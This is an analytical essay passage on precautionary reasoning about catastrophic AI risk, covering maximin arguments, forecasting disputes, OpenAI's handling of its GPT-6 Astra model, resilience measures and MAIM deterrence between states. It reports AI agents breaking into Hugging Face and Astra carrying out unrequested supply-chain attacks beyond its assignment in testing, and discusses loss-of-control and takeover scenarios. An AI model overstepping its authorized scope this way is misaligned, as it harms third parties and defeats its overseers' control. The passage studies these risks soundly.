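Indifference to further gains is much harder to establish. AI developers promise new medicines and faster economic growth, and a patient with an incurable disease has good reason to care about these gains. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can compensate for them. Human extinction plausibly qualifies on this reading. A disaster that kills thousands but doesn't destroy society may not, since governments routinely accept road deaths for the benefits of driving.

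Extinction or a pandemic that kills millions is plainly unacceptable, but Gardiner's argument also requires the cautious option to guarantee an acceptable outcome. An insurance contract provides such a guarantee. A single company that stops developing AI while its competitors continue guarantees very little, because one of them can still cause the catastrophe. A verified halt by every leading developer would come much closer to a guarantee. Whether AI meets Gardiner's conditions therefore depends partly on which precaution is proposed.

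The argument assumes that the probabilities are unknown, so the requirement of realism has to rest on something other than probability. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging plausibility by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, analogy and precedent. An AI-assisted pandemic meets these criteria fairly well, since natural pandemics have killed millions and Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax. The 2026 intrusions by AI agents are a partial precedent for loss of control, but a complete takeover has no precedent. Resnik also allows that a threat can be plausible even when people think it almost impossible, so his criteria are lenient. They exclude stories without supporting evidence or argument, but most sceptics about AI catastrophe want a stricter test.

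### When the precaution is dangerous too

Schneier objects that people who focus on the worst case consider the dangers of an action but neglect its benefits. They also treat ignorance as a reason to act, because they fill gaps in their knowledge with imagination, and they demand proof that a disaster is impossible, which nobody can supply. In security, worst-case thinking encourages escalation, since a government that cannot wait for evidence acts as if an attack were imminent.

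These objections are strong against the one percent doctrine but weaker against Gardiner's version, which covers only credible threats and takes into account the gains that caution would sacrifice. Schneier's remaining objection is harder to answer. He says worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite, because a nuclear power plant might melt down, but a society without enough power might collapse.

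The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle, which requires regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high, is incoherent. Regulation also carries possible risks, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. Defenders reply that this version is a straw man, because most real formulations apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. In support, the philosopher Daniel Steel found repeated historical cases in which delay led to lasting harm, whereas many supposed examples of excessive precaution involved either no regulation or a mild, easily reversed measure, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin.

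Steel's evidence favours precautions like those against saccharin, but some proposals for AI are much more drastic. The reply to Sunstein is also weaker for AI than for food additives, because people have suggested that catastrophe could come either from unrestrained AI or from conflicts that restraint might cause. Sunstein accepts a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic dangers to which nobody can assign probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for international regulation of AI, holds that this principle would justify intervention against existential risk from AI even without conclusive evidence. That may be right about regulation in general, but the principle gives no basis for choosing between two policies that might each end in catastrophe.

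The philosopher Neil Manson raised this difficulty in 2002. If the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution, then the mere possibility that the precaution leads to a catastrophe is enough to forbid it. One can always invent a way for a precaution to end in catastrophe, so the two possibilities cancel out. Gardiner's requirement of realism rules out invented catastrophes, such as a pause in AI angering a hidden civilization. When both catastrophes are realistic, however, somebody still has to judge which is more likely.

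A small calculation shows what this judgement involves. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and would avert a loss of 10,000 that otherwise occurs with probability p. It pays if

p × 10,000 > 10, so p must exceed 0.1%.

Now suppose that the precaution can itself cause an equal loss with probability r. It then pays only if

p × 10,000 > 10 + r × 10,000, so p must exceed r by more than 0.1 percentage points.

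Maximin gives the strange answer that the planner should reject the precaution, even if p is 10% and r is one in a million. The worst outcome with the precaution is a loss of 10,010, because the precaution itself adds 10, and the worst outcome without it is a loss of 10,000. Since both options can end in the same catastrophe and maximin ignores probability, it chooses between them by the trivial difference of 10.

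A pause in AI development would probably remove only part of the danger. Suppose that p is 5% and that researchers use the pause to improve their safeguards, which lowers p by a fifth, or one percentage point. The pause is then worthwhile if r is below 0.9%. Here r would include the chance that a less careful rival takes the lead during the pause and causes the catastrophe. If delayed medicines and lost growth raise the direct cost from 10 to 100, they cancel the whole benefit even if r is zero.

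A strike on a rival's data centre has a much larger r. Lonergan (2025) reports in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that some technologists think a rival's approach to superintelligence could open a window for a preventive strike. Suppose again that p is 5%, and that the strike lowers it only to 4% because the rival can rebuild. If the rival has nuclear weapons and the strike carries a 2% chance of a nuclear war as bad as the catastrophe, it does more harm than good. The attacker would also have to estimate p from the outside, and Lonergan doubts that states can define reliable signs that a rival is reaching the crucial point.

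The result also depends heavily on assuming that the two losses are equal. Someone who thinks a nuclear war would be only a tenth as bad as extinction would count its 2% as 0.2%, and the same strike would pass the test. If extinction is a million times worse than anything else, almost any action that makes it slightly less likely will pass. So the case for a strike can rest on a moral comparison that few people share, even when it appears to rest on evidence about the rival.

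### Whether probabilities can guide policy

All this requires estimates of p and r, and many people doubt that anyone can give them for an AI catastrophe. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on such estimates. They rely on the liberal-democratic principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster who wants to influence policy must therefore be able to justify the estimate.

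An insurer can justify a risk estimate with past accidents among similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low figure, and that this figure would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about. Astronomers have never observed a large asteroid impact, but they can justify an estimate of the risk by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and calculating the energy involved. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will manage it, so they consider estimates of extinction risk from AI to be guesswork.

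A good record on other questions doesn't help much either. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet an assessor would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster score higher. The fault is therefore very hard to detect, and it affects the rare events that matter here. They also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or forecasting, which would push the estimates upwards.

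The most careful exercise they discuss is a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 remained far apart. The table applies these estimates to the precaution that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 10,000, assuming it removes the whole danger.

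| Estimate of p | Net benefit if r is zero | Net benefit if r is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, upper quartile: 12% | 1,190 | 1,090 |
| AI experts, median: 3% | 290 | 190 |
| Superforecasters, upper quartile: 1% | 90 | −10 |
| Superforecasters, median: 0.38% | 28 | −72 |
| AI experts, lower quartile: 0.25% | 15 | −85 |

A precaution that carries no danger of its own is worth taking at every estimate in the table, even though the highest is 48 times the lowest. Some superforecasters might still reject it, because their lower quartile was too close to zero to read from the published graph. If the precaution has a 1% chance of causing an equal catastrophe, the typical expert and the typical superforecaster disagree about whether to take it. Their disagreement about the risk therefore matters less than it seems for cheap, safe precautions, but it determines whether they would accept a dangerous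 one.

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, defended the use of numbers soon afterwards in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She points out that people who avoid probabilities still make claims about the future, using words such as "negligible", which are as ambiguous as the phrases that troubled Kent. Numbers also show how a judgement changes. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. The figure was 45% in late January and reached 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, while the press was still publishing confident predictions in both directions.

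The Ukrainian example doesn't quite answer the objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of events like invasions, which have precedents and whose outcomes are soon known. Hickman's example of two people who disagree about AI is a better argument. One of them puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which this person thinks has a 1% chance of happening. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. Hickman doesn't mention this, but it is a good reason to write probabilities down, since doing so can reveal that a person's beliefs are inconsistent even when nobody can say whether they are true.

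Another reply, from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. In the terms of the calculation, this means that r is larger than the reduction in p, which requires comparing two quantities that they describe as too uncertain to estimate. Gardiner (2004) made a similar point about climate change, which could be much milder or much worse than expected. But he could add that the basic physics of greenhouse gases was well understood. AI has no equivalent theory, so the same uncertainty gives less support to any particular policy.

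If Narayanan and Kapoor are right to doubt that anyone can know the probabilities, AI meets the first of Gardiner's conditions for choosing by the worst case. To avoid choosing that way, they have to argue that the catastrophe is not realistic or that the proposed precautions sacrifice too much. They make the second argument about restrictions on openly released models, which would burden the companies and people who benefit from those models. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who replied reasonably added that the same policies should also help if the risk is high.

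The dispute returned to the news in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He spoke after the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Hubinger also said Anthropic was trying its best.

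Hubinger works on the problem every day, so his estimate deserves attention, but it is one person's judgement, and the news report gives no method for it. His 10% is more than three times the AI experts' median in 2022, and it covers a much shorter period. Those experts answered before GPT-4, so some of the difference may reflect what people have learned since. It could also arise because worried people are more likely to go into safety work. For a cheap and safe precaution, the uncertainty hardly matters, because 10% is a hundred times the threshold and Hubinger could be wrong by a factor of fifty without changing the answer. His estimate is much less useful for deciding on a strike or a long pause, because those decisions depend on r, which he wasn't estimating.

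### "Cannot rule out" in practice: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of its GPT-6 Astra model shows how a company can act on a possibility it cannot rule out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI's 2025 version of the framework requires safeguards for Critical capability during development as well as before release, so a finding about an unreleased model could immediately affect the company's internal work.

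OpenAI also stopped some training that summer, but in response to an incident that had already happened. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards for success. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*.

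On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra had in fact reached the Critical level in cyber, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organizations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days. Axios reported that OpenAI would restrict the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

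In August, anyone at OpenAI who wanted to treat Astra as an ordinary model bore the burden of proof. OpenAI's rule was more moderate than the ones Schneier attacks, though he would object that nobody can prove a negative. The rule concerned a capability, which evaluators can test for, and failure to rule out that capability led to tighter controls instead of a ban. If Astra had been below the threshold, OpenAI would have lost some weeks of work. The controls were also unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves. A rule like this also gives developers a reason to test well, because better tests are their only way to escape unnecessary controls.

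By September the capability was no longer in doubt, and the question was whether the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI proposed the release, set the standard and judged that it had met it. The Wingspread statement of 1998, a well-known formulation of the precautionary principle, also places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. But it requires an open and democratic process that includes the people who might be harmed, and they had no formal part in OpenAI's decision. Schneier thinks anyone who proposes a change should have to justify it, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because releasing Astra changed the world outside OpenAI and a law against releasing it would also have been a change, to the rules under which OpenAI works.

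Later tests suggest that the caution in August was reasonable. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version of Astra tested without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous use. According to The Next Web, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates measure the behaviour that the safeguards have to contain, not how often the released version would do the same.

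OpenAI applied a different standard to the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, by acting on a failure it had observed. It shelved the release planned for October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, Reuters said, citing the Wall Street Journal. "Cannot rule out" is most useful before there is such evidence, and it becomes less useful as models improve. If no developer can rule out a dangerous capability in any new model, the phrase no longer helps anyone decide which models need the strongest controls.

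### Setting limits to the worst case

Nuclear security planners can always imagine a stronger attacker, so they use a design basis threat, a written description of the attackers that a plant's defences must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version includes a well-trained and determined armed group, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The Commission keeps the exact numbers and weapons secret. Mock attackers regularly test the guards. Under a separate rule, the operator does not have to defend against an attack by an enemy of the United States, because that defence is the government's responsibility.

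This makes the worst case finite, so the operator knows when its defences are sufficient, inspectors can test them, and someone else is responsible for anything beyond the limit. But the limit depends on judgement and can reflect what operators are willing to pay. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office criticized how the Commission had revised its design basis threat after the attacks of September 2001. The Commission's staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the industry objected, which made it look as if the staff were considering what plants could reasonably defend against instead of what terrorists might do.

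A similar standard for an AI company might require it to protect its models from a professional criminal gang with an accomplice on the staff, and leave defence against a major power's intelligence service to the government. Researchers can also treat a hostile AI system as the attacker and ask whether the safeguards would hold. The main difficulty is that AI capabilities change quickly. Guns and explosives improve slowly, so a nuclear plant can keep much the same design basis for years. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber capability, the level below Critical, in February 2026, and it reached Critical seven months later. A description of the worst attacker that was adequate in February might have been out of date by the autumn.

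The alternative is to prepare for damage without deciding which attacker or accident will cause it. Jackson (2026) argues for this kind of resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper. He starts from sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack for correcting errors. AI agents act fast, and companies are adding them to systems that already fit this description, so Jackson expects frequent AI accidents even where people try to prevent them.

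Jackson considers four futures, all with large benefits from AI. In the mildest, accidents are small and local. In the second, they do more harm, but still less than AI's benefits. In the third, the harm slightly exceeds the benefits, and in the worst, accidents come close to a global catastrophe. Jackson compares AI accidents to fires and looks for firebreaks, which stop an accident from spreading. A company can limit how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake produces a few unwanted orders instead of thousands. A data centre operator can develop ways to shut down one misbehaving system without cutting off other customers. He also recommends fallbacks, such as a power grid that can still be run by hand or a bank account that a person's AI agent cannot access.

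Such measures avoid much of the difficulty about p and r. A limit on orders is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it works whether the agent is faulty, controlled by a criminal or pursuing its own aims. It is useful in all four futures, so a planner can adopt it without knowing which one will occur. Resilience still costs money, because a grid operator has to maintain manual controls and train people to use them. Companies may also hesitate to pay for protection that a careless business partner could undo. Jackson thinks they would have to solve this problem together or with help from government.

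Jackson goes further and claims that resilience could decide the competition between countries. In his illustration, the country that comes second in the race to advanced AI has 5% lower losses from accidents and eventually overtakes the winner. A numerical example shows when this could happen. Suppose the winner gains 100 a year from AI and loses 98 to accidents, so that it keeps 2. With 5% lower losses, the runner-up keeps 6.9. If the winner starts five years earlier, its lead is 10, and the runner-up makes that up in about two years. But if the winner loses only 20 a year to accidents, it keeps 80 and the runner-up keeps 81, so the runner-up would need 400 years to make up a five-year head start. Jackson's claim therefore depends on accident losses that nearly equal or exceed the benefits of AI. He himself says that resilience matters more as the risk becomes more severe.

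The four futures also deliberately stop short of human extinction. A power grid that people can run by hand helps after an AI system has failed, but it offers little protection against a system that can stop people from taking back control. A government that takes this possibility seriously still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it and how much danger to accept from the preventive measures.

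## Deterring rival states from building superintelligence

A government that fears a rival's AI project can attack it, accept the danger, or warn the rival that it may attack, hoping that it won't have to. Many strategists credit such warnings with preventing nuclear war. Under the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), governments would use them to prevent a country from building superintelligence on its own.

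### What a deterrent threat needs

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Glenn Snyder worked out much of the theory of deterrence around 1960. Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. A government that wants to keep a neighbour from seizing an island can threaten to bomb the neighbour's ports if the island falls (punishment), or station enough troops on the island to defeat a landing (denial). Denial is often easier to believe, because troops under attack will fight anyway, whereas a government that has already lost the island may decide that bombing the ports would only make things worse.

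Schelling contrasted deterrence with compellence, which uses threats to make an opponent stop or undo something it is already doing. If a neighbour's troops have already landed, a government has to make them leave, which is usually harder than keeping them away. The neighbour would have to retreat in public, whereas one that never invaded can claim it never meant to invade. The government also has to set a deadline, or the neighbour can keep promising to leave later.

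A threat works only if the opponent knows which act will trigger a response (the red line) and the threatening state can tell when the opponent has crossed it. The state needs the means to respond, and the opponent has to believe it would use them. The opponent must also understand the threat, control its own people well enough to comply, and have assurance that complying will spare it. Someone told to stop or be shot has no reason to stop if the gunman seems likely to shoot anyway.

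David Abecassis uses a similar list of seven conditions in *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, though Abecassis writes for himself. He adds that the opponent must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line, and that the threatened harm must outweigh the expected gain. American efforts to protect Taiwan meet the first of these two conditions well, because China cannot take the island by force without an attack that everyone would see.

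### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March of that year. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it.
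2. States will notice when a rival is getting close.
3. They are able to sabotage the rival's project.
4. Because every state knows this, each one holds back.

The first premise covers two dangers. A rival that controls a superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else, and a rival that loses control of one could endanger everyone, including itself. Fear of either danger alone would give a state a reason to act.

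The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder of increasingly severe measures, which begins with espionage and covert sabotage, moves to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and ends with wider hostilities. The rival would have a chance to stop at each stage.

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as a forecast of what states will do anyway and partly as a policy for making the resulting standoff safer. Under the policy, states would discuss red lines, let one another verify what their data centres are doing, and build those data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them.

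The proposal drew criticism within days. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the main critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Their general reply is that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. They argue that if states are going to consider sabotage anyway, it is better to give the threats some structure.

### Would superintelligence give one state a decisive advantage?

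The fear of domination depends on the idea that automated AI research could give one state a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja call fully automated research an "intelligence recursion" and argue that it could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous lead in ability. The resulting weapons might include defences that make other countries' nuclear missiles useless. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia or China, because no one could force the winner to keep them.

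Critics question whether the gap would become large enough. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that progress was fairly steady from 2022 to 2025 and that China stayed only about six months behind the United States. A country that falls behind may also be able to steal the leader's model. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five recognized security levels, and that only the fifth would stop a determined effort by a powerful state.

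Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also explain why reaching superintelligence first might not give a country a decisive advantage. If AI systems pass through numbered levels of capability, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. This is at least as plausible as what believers in a decisive advantage seem to imagine, which is a single level that lets a country defeat any rival below it, even one just a level behind. In the first case, the size of the lead is what matters, and the second country can reduce it through theft, imitation or sabotage.

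Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power. The nuclear power can block most cyberattacks by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. More exotic methods, such as swarms of tiny drones that jam missile launchers, are unlikely to reach every weapon. If a country has 600 warheads and an attack disables 95% of them, 30 remain, and if the attacker's defences stop nine out of ten of those, three get through. An attacker might accept such losses for world domination, but few governments would. Delaney therefore distinguishes an advantage that lets a state get its way from a greater one that lets it do so with negligible losses.

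Hendrycks and Khoja reply that no government can base its security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. This reply doesn't show that a decisive advantage is likely, but it may be enough for MAIM, because the first premise mainly concerns what governments fear. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to dominate the world would have the same reason for sabotage as one that was right.

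There is little sign so far that governments believe this. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr says most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and regard putting AI to use as being as important as having the best model. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Mazarr shares the view attributed to the Chinese experts. He expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and at different times in different fields, with years of testing and manufacturing between a discovery and its military use.

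The other half of the premise, that a rival might lose control of its system, does not depend on a gap between countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very fast recursive self-improvement makes loss of control more likely, so the process that is supposed to give one state a decisive advantage may give it to none. This is a good reason not to race, but it should not reassure a rival, because a runaway American system could harm China as much as one under American control.

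### Can states see a bid coming?

A deterrent threat needs a red line, and Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of a recursion, in which AI systems design the next generation without human help. They think disruption is clearly justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival country is doing this.

Abecassis thinks this line comes too late and would be too hard to observe. Once a recursion is under way, there could be very little time to respond. A country could also approach the line through "salami slicing", taking steps so small that none justifies an attack. AI systems already help with AI research, and their share of the work can grow without any obvious break. Drawing the line earlier is also hard, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too. And developers can make a finished model considerably more capable with further training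 or better software around it, so a test may not show what the model will do later. MIRI's essay therefore recommends a much earlier red line, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, even though this would delay some of AI's benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no one has tested that threat by taking down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a line drawn at "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone.

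The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks. The United States is vague about how it would respond to an attack on the grid, but a national blackout would be obvious. American policy on Taiwan also leaves the response uncertain, but the act itself would be unmistakable. With a recursion, it would also be unclear whether the act had begun, since it would take place inside a company's buildings and differ only by degrees from what the company did the month before.

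*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, examines what spies could see of a rival's AI work. Computing power, chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less than its American competitors, and senior US officials said it had surprised them. Arnold also worries that breakthroughs may come faster than intelligence agencies can analyse them, and that work spread across many laboratories is hard to follow. Spying could also raise tensions, because a spy who can measure a project's progress can probably steal its secrets.

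Arnold describes two kinds of error. In a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that China is racing towards superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. In a false negative, American spies miss a new design that gives China the lead.

False positives could be common. Suppose rival countries have 1,000 large AI projects, of which 5% are real bids for superintelligence, and monitoring catches 80% of the real bids but wrongly flags 10% of the other projects. It would then flag 40 real bids and 95 other projects.

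real bids flagged: 80% × 50 = 40

other projects flagged: 10% × 950 = 95

share of flagged projects that are real bids: 40 ÷ 135 = about 30%

A state that sabotaged every flagged project would hit a harmless one about seven times in ten, and it would still miss ten real bids for superintelligence. The monitoring isn't especially inaccurate, but harmless projects are 19 times as common as real bids, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

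Even if monitoring caught every real bid, the share of flagged projects that are real bids would rise only to about 34%, whereas reducing false alarms from 10% to 1% would raise it to about 81%. The state could also wait for a second source to confirm the first. If both sources were equally accurate and made their errors independently, about 77% of the projects they both flagged would be real bids, but the state would miss 18 of the 50 real ones. However, two sources that both rely on chip purchases would often make the same mistakes.

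False alarms also weaken the assurance on which deterrence depends. In this example, a country that runs 20 large projects and makes no bid for superintelligence should still expect rivals to sabotage two of them. Its leaders therefore have reason to protect their data centres and hide their work, and both precautions would look suspicious from outside.

The calculation supports MAIM's emphasis on inspection. An inspector who can check what a data centre is doing could rule out many false alarms. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections and devices that verify the location of chips. The calculation also supports starting at the bottom of the escalation ladder, because a 30% chance that a project is dangerous may justify a demand for an inspection but not a missile strike.

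Getting a rival to accept inspections is harder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. In MIRI's essay, Abecassis calls this circular, because a state is supposed to get transparency by making the threat but needs transparency to know when to carry it out. The state would have to threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, which is a much more aggressive policy.

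Security involves a similar tension. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that AI projects would need to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but not so secure that rival governments cannot watch and sabotage them. They think current projects, which use many thousands of advanced chips, are probably visible and vulnerable enough, but that this could change.

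Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this would be true of any race to superintelligence. They are right that governments would spy on one another and make mistakes even without MAIM. But a standing commitment to attack makes each mistake more dangerous. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised this as a main concern in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published in the same month as the proposal. They predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's projects almost to the point of paranoia.

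### Would sabotage work?

Advanced AI development is an easy target in some ways. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

The harder question is how long a project would take to recover, which Abecassis considers for each method of sabotage. Saboteurs might corrupt a model during training, but developers watch a model's performance closely and can go back to an earlier saved version. A cyberweapon might destroy chips, as the Stuxnet worm destroyed Iranian centrifuges, but Stuxnet probably reached only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. Chips of different kinds in many buildings would be harder to destroy than centrifuges, and operators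 who noticed the attack could turn off the power. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis knows of, American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued more slowly. He has never seen a team halt AI development, even with physical strikes, though he admits that the sample is small. These results come from MIRI's essay and depend on the game designers' assumptions.

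Physical attacks would have to hit many targets over a wide area. Mazarr, summarizing the commentary by Rehman and colleagues, says that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney mentions in a note that China has a further problem, because American commanders seem to have no way of knowing that an incoming Chinese long-range missile carries a conventional warhead. They could therefore mistake a strike on a data centre in Texas for the start of a nuclear war.

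If Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, as reported, then a state has been willing to attack commercial data centres, and neither distance from the front line nor ownership by a large American company protects them. The strikes would be much weaker evidence for MAIM. The Gulf states have no nuclear weapons, so Iran would not have risked nuclear retaliation, as China would by hitting a data centre on American soil. Damage to cloud services is also little evidence that the same state could stop a well-protected project to build superintelligence. Above all, a strike is not an example of deterrence unless the attacker had first drawn a red line around AI development and the victim had crossed it.

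Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage can do more than delay dangerous AI. They argue that chips and algorithms would keep improving while large projects were under attack, until developers could build dangerous systems without large data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja don't dispute that MAIM is temporary. They want it to hold for some years, until states can agree on a more reliable, verifiable arrangement.

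A delay can be useful if it is long enough compared with the gap between the countries. If China is six months behind, sabotage that sets the United States back by six months removes the American lead. But a slightly longer delay would put China ahead, giving the United States the same reason to attack Chinese projects. The result could be the slower race that Abecassis saw in his exercises, in which neither country gives up.

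### Would each side hold back?

Rehman and colleagues raised what may be the most serious problem with MAIM as a form of deterrence. A country loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, but continuing gives it some chance of success. Deterrence by denial therefore gives it little reason to stop.

Suppose a project costs 1, success is worth 100, and a rival manages to stop the project with probability s. A country that goes ahead can expect

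(1 − s) × 100 − 1

This is above zero as long as s is less than 99%, so sabotage would have to be almost certain to succeed. Suppose the rival also punishes the country when it stops the project, for example by attacking other industries, and that this does damage worth 50. The country can then expect

(1 − s) × 100 − 1 − 50 × s

This is positive only if s is below 66%. The threat now works even if sabotage is much less reliable, but it has become a threat of punishment. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic in MIRI's essay, and warns that punishment carries a much greater danger of uncontrolled escalation than denial does.

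The value of success matters as much as the probability of sabotage. A government that feared losing control of its own system would value success at much less than 100, so a weaker threat could dissuade it. Cautious leaders might also refuse to risk a huge investment even when the average result favoured going ahead. Abecassis allows for this caution, but he thinks fear of a rival's victory could have the opposite effect and make leaders more willing to gamble.

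Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even against a government determined to continue. Such a government would have to spend money protecting its project, which leaves less for research. The threats could also push it towards slower and less dangerous methods. If it ignored every warning, other states would know its intentions were hostile and could consider stronger measures. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival down, but a weaker defence of deterrence, which is supposed to make sabotage unnecessary.

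The threat also has to be credible. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government planning to sabotage an American project would have to take that possibility seriously, and it might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr identified another weakness, which Mazarr later restated. A country that reaches superintelligence before the attack could use it to prevent the attack, and the threat would then lose its force.

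Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, because a project's leaders will still expect their project to fail. Yet they also want early acts of sabotage to warn a government that it has crossed a line. If a sabotaged training run fails, the developers may blame a faulty chip, and even if they suspect sabotage, they won't know who is objecting. A state that wants to send a clear warning therefore has to give up some of the secrecy that makes covert sabotage safe.

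Delaney estimates how MAIM would turn out if the United States leads and China objects. He gives a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. His figures also imply probabilities for the ways MAIM could fail.

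| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not delay American AI by six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay, but the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

The exact percentages mean little because the inputs are one researcher's judgements, but comparing the last two rows is more informative. For every three cases in which Chinese sabotage leads to restraint, there are two in which the United States suffers serious sabotage and carries on. Some of those two-in-five cases might stay limited to hacking, but some might become wars. Even the successful cases mostly begin with an attack, so the original threat failed to deter.

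### A qualified defence

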